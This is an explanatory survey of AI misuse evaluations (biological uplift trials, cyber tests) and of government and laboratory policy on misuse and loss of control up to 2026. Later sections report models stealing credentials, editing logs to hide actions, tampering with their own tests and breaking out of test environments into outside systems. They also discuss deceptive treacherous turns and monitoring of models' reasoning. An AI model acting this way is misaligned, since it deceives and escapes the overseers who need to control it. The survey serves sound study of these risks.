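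The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends the company. Critics had compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had long allowed people to make fake pictures without disaster. The essay replies that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It argues that AI research can make sustainable progress only if researchers consider how people might misuse released models.

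This defence is stronger as an argument about habits than as one about GPT-2. Developers who might one day build a model too dangerous to publish would need practice in deciding what to withhold, whom to trust with it and what evidence would change their minds. GPT-2 let them practise when a mistake would do little harm. By November, others had released larger models, and the delay could achieve little beyond this practice. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

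Later writers treated the staged release of GPT-2 as a useful but incomplete precedent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release. It notes that auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

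*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an example of a staged release that failed. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the model's weights later. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, but useful research on a model's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Nobody can recall the leaked copies, either.

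### A weak system that works for anyone

In 2004, Yudkowsky predicted that al-Qaeda programmers who built a superintelligence would lose control of it. In 2019, the Middlebury researchers trained an AI on jihadist writing, and it produced similar text, as it was trained to do.

Yudkowsky's prediction assumed a system so capable that any mistake about its goal would be fatal. GPT-2 was far less capable. A propagandist who asked it for a news story and got nonsense could throw the text away and try again, and on common subjects would need only a few attempts, so GPT-2 could fail half the time and still be useful. In his view, the same failure rate in a superintelligence would make its owner's intentions nearly irrelevant.

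His argument also concerned the people who build an AI, who would have to solve the control problem before they could use it for anything. OpenAI had already built GPT-2, so an extremist group needed only a copy, some texts and enough skill to fine-tune it. A model that anybody can download will have many more users than builders, and some of those users will have bad intentions even if very few of the builders do.

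GPT-2 was obedient only in the sense that it had no aims that competed with its user's and no ability to object. It did not understand orders and carry them out, and its output often strayed from the subject. In Yudkowsky's terms from 2001, it was a tool, like a toaster oven, although it worked with language. He had hoped that an AI with a conscience would refuse to help malicious users. Since GPT-2 could not do this, OpenAI had to decide who should have access to it, and it lost that control once the weights were public.

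OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for spam, fraud and propaganda, and nobody expected it to kill millions of people. Somebody who ranks dangers by how many lives they threaten could therefore accept every finding about GPT-2 and still put the control problem first, on the grounds that a misaligned superintelligence would be the larger source of catastrophe. Misuse of a weak, obedient model would cast doubt on that ranking only if the model could help its user do something far worse than write a false news story.

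## Misuse evaluations of language models (2022–2026)

GPT-2 could help people write spam and propaganda. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers and AI companies began to ask whether newer language models could help people kill on a large scale, especially with biological weapons. A misuse evaluation tests whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. Early evaluations found that models helped little or not at all. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help even well-resourced attackers.

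### How an evaluation works

Testers begin by deciding who the attacker is and what he or she lacks. A novice who wants to reproduce a known disease lacks almost everything, while a well-funded laboratory that wants to design a new one may lack only a few rare specialists. A model that teaches basic laboratory methods would help the novice but not the laboratory.

Testers cannot safely test the attack itself, so they choose a proxy, a less dangerous task that needs some of the same knowledge or skill. The proxy might be an exam on laboratory methods, a written plan that experts mark, or practical work with a harmless organism.

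Misuse evaluations also need a comparison, because a chatbot that recites a dangerous fact adds nothing if a search engine would have supplied it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) left open whether the models of the time taught dangerous subjects better than search engines, but gave reasons why later models might. A model can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and mention things the user did not know to ask about. The paper's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons failed. One hypothesis is that its chief scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

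An uplift trial compares people who have only the internet with people who also have a language model. Uplift is how much better the second group does. Testers can express it as a ratio or as a difference, and the two measures can rank the same results differently. A model that raises the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent triples it but adds only two percentage points, while a model that raises it from 30 to 60 per cent only doubles it but adds 30 points.

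A cheaper method is to give the model an exam and compare its score with human experts' scores. This measures how well the model answers questions, but not whether a novice could use the information.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold for concern, ideally before seeing the results, and decides what to do if the model reaches it. Company frameworks now tie such thresholds to particular safeguards, such as filters or tighter security. Because a determined attacker might get round these safeguards, testers often switch them off for the trial to measure what the model could do if they failed.

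### From a classroom exercise to controlled trials

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how scientists produce viruses and pointed to published papers. They refused none of one group's requests.

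Soice and colleagues concluded from a classroom exercise that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise was too slight to support this, because no group worked with a search engine alone and nobody did any laboratory work. They also conceded that none of the four viruses in the exercise was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, because each was either very hard to make or unlikely to spread widely enough. They called the exercise qualitative, not a rigorous experiment, and published it because they found the models' answers worrying.

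The research organisation RAND added a comparison group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work each, to plan a biological attack on behalf of an invented group, such as a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

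Experts marked each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its practicality. RAND multiplied the two marks and took the square root, because an attack has to succeed on both counts. Marks of 9 and 1 therefore give a score of 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan reached the level RAND called satisfactory. The highest score, 5.24, went to one of three extra teams. Its members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, but they scored well mainly because they read scientific papers carefully. Fewer experts marked their plan, so the score is not strictly comparable. Still, who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

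OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

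Neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, though it noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had measured nothing else. Scientists usually use such corrections to prevent false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that with dangerous models a missed warning may do much more harm than a false one. A trial of 100 people could also detect only very large effects.

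In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive. Both results came from models available in 2023, which later models have surpassed.

### Passing the virologists

By 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In its hardest form, each question lists several statements, and a person or model earns credit only by picking out all the true ones and no false ones. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75 per cent of the time would get only about 24 per cent of such questions right.

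On a test of virology knowledge, expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original study outscored 94 per cent of them, even within their own specialities. The test soon stopped being useful as a warning, because every model Anthropic compared in May 2025 had passed the expert average. It also covers only part of what an attacker would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

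### Claude Opus 4 and the decision to be cautious

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an uplift trial and described it in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for people with only basic internet resources, 42 per cent for those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 per cent for those who had Opus 4.

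Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and thought that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic decided was too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

The caution was reasonable, because the trial was very imprecise. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on either side of both averages. Combining the ends of those ranges gives an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, or from clearly acceptable to alarming. The trial also could not have reached Anthropic's upper limit, because the control group averaged 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, though Anthropic had an alternative limit based on raw figures. All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors.

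Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), though it said in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Automatic filters check users' requests and the model's answers for a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are meant to stop methods that reliably unlock long, detailed assistance, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

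More than 100 security measures protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, copying them would take a long time, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing the theft. Even with these measures, the company still considered itself vulnerable to state-backed attackers, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

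OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, while admitting in the product's system card that it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable.

Most developers had less evidence than this. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, with an uplift trial, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 the year before. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests measured too little to be reassuring and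 their results made the danger plausible.

### Exam questions and laboratory benches

Two trials published in February 2026 used models from 2025, several of them the same, but got very different results. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

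| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with language models | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on dangerous human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Growing human cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |

In computer-based tasks, novices using the models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices became 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so at least some novices made the results worse.

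The sample was small and somewhat unusual. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests, though each answered many questions. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models did not report difficulty getting past safeguards. This is worrying, but some may have run into refusals without mentioning them. The models also predated many of the stricter filters that companies later added.

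In the laboratory, participants had to work out which materials and methods to use. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together resemble virus production, all done with a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The models had no safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People with a model got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate.

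The trial could not settle this because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a beginner learns to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it. The models also gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA to use, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

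The two trials are consistent if a novice with a good model was no longer held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, but still lacked practical skill. They do not show that this lack of skill will remain an obstacle. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them were improving.

### Known weapons and new ones

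By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make, obtain and use existing types of weapons. It has "CB-2" capability if it can give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to create new types.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The following month, it put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in its *System Card* (2026), and it did so again for Mythos 5.1.

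Misuse involving a known disease could kill millions of people, far more than anyone feared from GPT-2, but it is unlikely to kill everyone. A team that could design something much worse would come closer to the existential risks that concerned Bostrom. CB-2 is therefore the more important threshold for anyone who ranks misuse and misalignment by severity, but the evidence on it is the weakest.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that verdict. The verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a few specialists, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had two or three hours, while the model had a computing budget of about $50, much less than an expert's time would cost for the same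 hours. The model might have done better with a larger budget. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although outsiders had examined other risks.

False alarms also hinder legitimate research, because people who study disease ask many of the same questions as people who want to spread it. When a biology question seemed risky, the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's publicly available model, passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. The system had therefore been diverting many ordinary questions about health and biology before the August change.

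### Cyberattacks

Cyber evaluations need less guesswork than biological ones because the test can be almost the same as a real attack. Testers can let a model look for flaws in a real program on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in. A high score on such a test is therefore better evidence of danger than a high score on a virology exam.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical, the company's highest level of concern about cyber capability. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

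OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. During 2026, it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI strengthened its protections but still released the model to the public in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

Such abilities would be as useful to a misaligned model trying to escape its developer's control as to a criminal. Cyber evaluations have produced evidence about both misuse and misalignment. In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recently disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

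Outside the laboratory, AI has changed how many security flaws people find more clearly than how many they exploit. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

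Because the number of recorded flaws doubled, a constant share of 1.4 per cent means that attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Defenders also search for flaws, and everyone is safer when they repair one before an attacker finds it. The figures confirm the forecast in the 2018 malicious use report that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws, but they do not show how many of the attacks involved AI or how much damage those attacks did.

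Weaknesses in encryption are harder to repair than flaws in a single program, since thousands of products may rely on the same method. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not think the weaknesses posed an immediate threat to the public.

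In this case, ordinary research created the danger before any malicious person had asked for help. The findings are an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. As with GPT-2, keeping them secret works only until another laboratory reaches the same results.

### Why misuse was easier to test than loss of control

People have made biological weapons and broken into computers before, so testers know roughly what an attacker has to do. They can divide an attack into stages and ask specialists to grade each one. Loss of control to a superintelligence has never happened, so nobody can list its stages with similar confidence.

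Misuse tests can also use human performance as a baseline. Testers can report that a model did better than 94 per cent of virologists, or that novices did no better with it than without it. Tests of whether a system would resist correction have no equivalent human baseline.

Governments already employed people to prevent weapons from spreading, but no agency had decades of experience with misaligned machines. Since February 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency has secret knowledge that a company cannot have, and it shares only general results with Anthropic.

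Misalignment is also difficult to test for because a model with bad goals might feign good behaviour, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Testers can find out whether a model can help with a weapon by removing its refusals and asking it. But a misaligned model might also hide its knowledge of weapons, so misuse tests of very advanced models could be unreliable too.

Developers have therefore tended to test for abilities that would make a loss of control possible. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how well the model wrote software and did AI research, and asked its own researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. All of them said it could not. The company admitted there was no "bright line" at which such abilities became concerning. Anthropic's biological trial was imprecise, but it at least compared people attempting something close to the harm being assessed.

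Misuse is easier to measure, so there are more figures on it for companies and officials to act on. This may help explain why misuse received so much attention in the 2020s, but it is not evidence that misuse is the larger danger.

### From a proxy to an attack

The main doubt about biological evaluations is whether a good result on a proxy predicts a successful attack. Suppose a novice has a 20 per cent chance of writing a sound plan and a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out, which gives a 0.2 per cent chance of doing both. If a model raises the first figure to 60 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance triples to 0.6 per cent, but 994 out of 1,000 such novices would still fail.

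It is also unknown how many people would attempt a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Only 36 of them used a biological weapon, and those killed an average of 0.25 people each. OpenAI found that detailed and dangerous information was already easier to obtain online than it had expected. If such information has been available for years and biological attacks are still so rare, something else must usually prevent them, such as lack of skill, equipment or desire.

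This history is less reassuring about attacks that would need to succeed only once. It also comes from a period when nobody could consult a patient expert at any hour. Some attackers with the desire and equipment may have lacked only advice, as Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did.

Experts disagree about how much of a barrier practical skill is. Some of those Anthropic consulted thought that others had overstated it, and the company said it did not know how uplift in a trial would translate into real-world uplift. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left out important parts of the problem. Its participants did not have to set up a laboratory or acquire materials, which would have made the work harder, but they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take years.

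### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards depend on the developer's control over the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious customers and fix newly discovered weaknesses. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and users can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals.

A developer can still use an evaluation to help decide whether to publish a model's weights, but the evaluation cannot help with a comparable model that another developer has already released. If an open model reaches the same capability level some months after a closed one, the closed model's safeguards have delayed misuse by those months, while also inconveniencing biologists who do legitimate work.

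Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Soice and colleagues recommended in 2023 that every company selling synthetic DNA check its orders for dangerous sequences, and noted that many did not. Such checks do not depend on chatbots refusing requests, and they would also stop some attackers who had never used a chatbot.

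## Government and laboratory policies (2023–2026): misuse and loss of control compared

Nearly all the documents that governments and laboratories published name both misuse and loss of control as dangers, though misuse usually comes first and often has the more detailed rules. The documents therefore only partly support the idea that policy followed the results of misuse tests and by 2025 focused only on misuse.

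The Biden administration issued *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Two days later in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and all three companies later rewrote theirs. In 2025, California enacted SB 53 and the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which shows companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The table lists the dangers in the order each text gives them and also covers the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

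| Text | Dangers, in order | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; evading human control | Developers of the largest models report training and test results to the government |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse; problems of control | Nothing binding |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; early signs of self-replication | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
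| Anthropic, 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by the model; automated research | Regular public reports on risk |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; persuasion; autonomy | No release of a model still rated above Medium with its safeguards on |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
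| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Autonomy; biology; cyberattacks; automated research | A plan for tighter security and limits on use at each threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research; misalignment | A review of the safety case before release of a model past a threshold |
| EU code, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | Signatories assess and limit all four and report serious incidents |
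| SB 53, 2025 | Help with weapons; crimes by unsupervised AI; evading control | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| International report, 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions, including loss of control; wider social harms | Nothing |

Every text lists misuse first except DeepMind's of 2024, which lists dangers alphabetically and so starts with autonomy, a model's ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running. The order of a list is weak evidence of what its writers feared most, and a better guide is what they required people to do about each danger.

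### From the executive order to SB 53

The executive order begins with the harms of "irresponsible use", including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and risks to national security. Its opening section adds that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, by contrast, had argued that the principles of a superintelligence's makers would hardly affect what it did.

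The order mentions uncontrolled AI later, when it defines the models that most concerned the government as those that could help non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human oversight through deception. A company that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train such a model had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests, including any for self-replication. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

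The order also required agencies that fund life sciences research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This was a practical barrier to a biological attack, but the order required only a report to address the risk of a model evading control. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

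The Bletchley Declaration gave the two dangers almost equal standing. Its signatories, who included the United States and China, encouraged developers to be open about their plans to limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". But according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a summary by the British defence and aerospace trade body ADS, they were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, which are all fields in which people already attack one another.

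The laboratories' policies did not all change in the same direction. In 2023, Anthropic's threshold for self-replication was more exact than its threshold for misuse. A model would reach the self-replication threshold by passing half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could operate and copy itself without help, while the misuse threshold depended on experts' judgment that the model substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. By 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy to add a threshold for models in a position to carry out serious sabotage. The same revision dropped its firm promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, which weakened the policy for both misuse and loss of control.

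OpenAI's first framework treated autonomy as dangerous because criminals could use an autonomous model to run large operations that were hard to shut down, and because the model might copy itself to other computers or acquire resources. The 2025 revision stopped tracking autonomy as a separate category. It still tracked self-improvement, the mechanism of Good's intelligence explosion, so it retained part of the early writers' worry.

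DeepMind, by contrast, added misalignment to its policy in 2025. It proposed automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that the model was working against its operators. DeepMind acknowledged that models might one day reason in ways people could not monitor, and for that case it proposed only further research.

The EU code lists loss of control second, ahead of cyberattacks. Companies that sign must assess it as thoroughly as weapons risks. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory under the AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine companies that neglect them.

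SB 53 is in one respect stricter about misalignment than about misuse. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A developer has to report misuse only once somebody has suffered serious harm. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies the law covers, since their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

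The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to supporting the common impression that misuse became the main concern. Four of its eight chapters on particular risks cover malicious use, and one covers loss of control. The difference depends partly on how the risks are defined, because fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons are easy to tell apart, while loss of control is a single subject with many disputed versions.

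*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) sorted almost 195,000 questions from widely used AI benchmarks by the risks named in the EU rules. None of the questions tested for evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Most concerned ordinary faults, such as making up facts, rather than misuse. The count covers public benchmarks, but laboratories run many of their tests for dangerous abilities privately.

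### Why misuse had the firmer rules

Governments assign problems to the agencies they already have. Police could arrest a person who ordered the ingredients of a nerve agent, and an intelligence service could watch a hostile state's hackers, but neither had comparable powers over a misaligned model. When the Biden administration wrote its 2023 executive order on AI, it could assign the questions about weapons to the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy.

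Existing agencies were just as well suited to handling cyberattacks. In June 2026, Trump issued an order inviting companies to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order did not let the government approve or block a release.

Measurement mattered too. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a risk had to be measurable, as well as plausible, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, to become a tracked category with thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI put several abilities that did not meet all these criteria on a separate list for research, including acting independently for long periods, replicating without help, undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly on tests. Bostrom's treacherous turn would require much the same abilities.

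The rule is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, since nobody can enforce a threshold that can't be measured. But it means that a danger can go without a firm threshold for reasons unrelated to its size. OpenAI also applied the rule to misuse, and left nuclear and radiological weapons on the research list.

Politics reinforced the preference for addressing misuse. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Four months later, the US government renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", again naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

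The new names changed what ministers talked about more than what British researchers did. The British institute continued to test whether models could replicate themselves, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for outside research on alignment. Still, "demonstrable" is a demanding standard for a danger whose worst form has never occurred, and the founding writers' central argument was that waiting for a demonstration would be fatal.

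### Models that broke in by themselves

During 2026, smaller demonstrations of loss of control began to appear. In September, the journalist Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) described models that stole user credentials, edited their own logs to hide what they had done and tampered with the tests meant to assess them, sometimes without any human request. Piper also mentioned a large cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts many open models.

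Piper was more worried that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to hand most of the work of developing AI to AI systems, until people did little more than read results and review reports. The companies would reduce human oversight on purpose to make faster progress, so this kind of loss of control could happen without a malicious user or a sudden escape.

The same month, researchers at Anthropic warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) urged people to take the warning seriously but not to use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. Even a company that sincerely fears its own products can benefit from rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

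On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" here meant AI in general, in line with Trump's preferred term. The name therefore does not refer specifically to the superintelligence that early AI risk writers discussed.

The text is nevertheless closer to the control problem than most American policy of the previous year. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out what it asks of each company:

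- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

Under one clause, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connected this clause to a series of company disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported their own incidents.

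In another incident soon after, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this led the administration's new AI task force to take its first action, telling companies to report and immediately correct any "rogue behavior" by their products.

When the task force formally began work on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Control was again listed last, but it had its own heading. The task force also planned a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model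 ignore its safeguards). The same system would therefore receive reports of both malicious users and misbehaving models.

The people in charge help to explain this. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and a defence undersecretary is building the reporting system. Security officials had naturally concentrated on misuse because their job was to deal with hostile people. The incidents brought part of the control problem into that job, because a model that breaks into a government website is a familiar kind of security breach, whether or not anyone told it to.

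In December, the companies agreed to deadlines for their promises. They would form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House wanted the controls to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", as quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

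All of this remains voluntary. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry administration, but no penalty under the accord.

### Human control in Washington and Beijing

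China had been preparing for similar dangers. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) described a new Chinese safety framework that warned that AI development could become self-accelerating. Thorbecke urged the two countries to slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account, quoted in Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a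 new front*, said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

A promise to keep people involved in military decisions addresses only part of the founders' concern. It might stop a government from letting a machine decide whether to launch a strike, but it would not help much if the machine could deceive the officer who approved the strike. It also does not limit misuse by the state, because an officer in full control of a weapon can still order a massacre.

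The clearest official version of the founders' argument in 2026 was an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also describes an intelligence explosion in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the main steps of that argument years or decades earlier.

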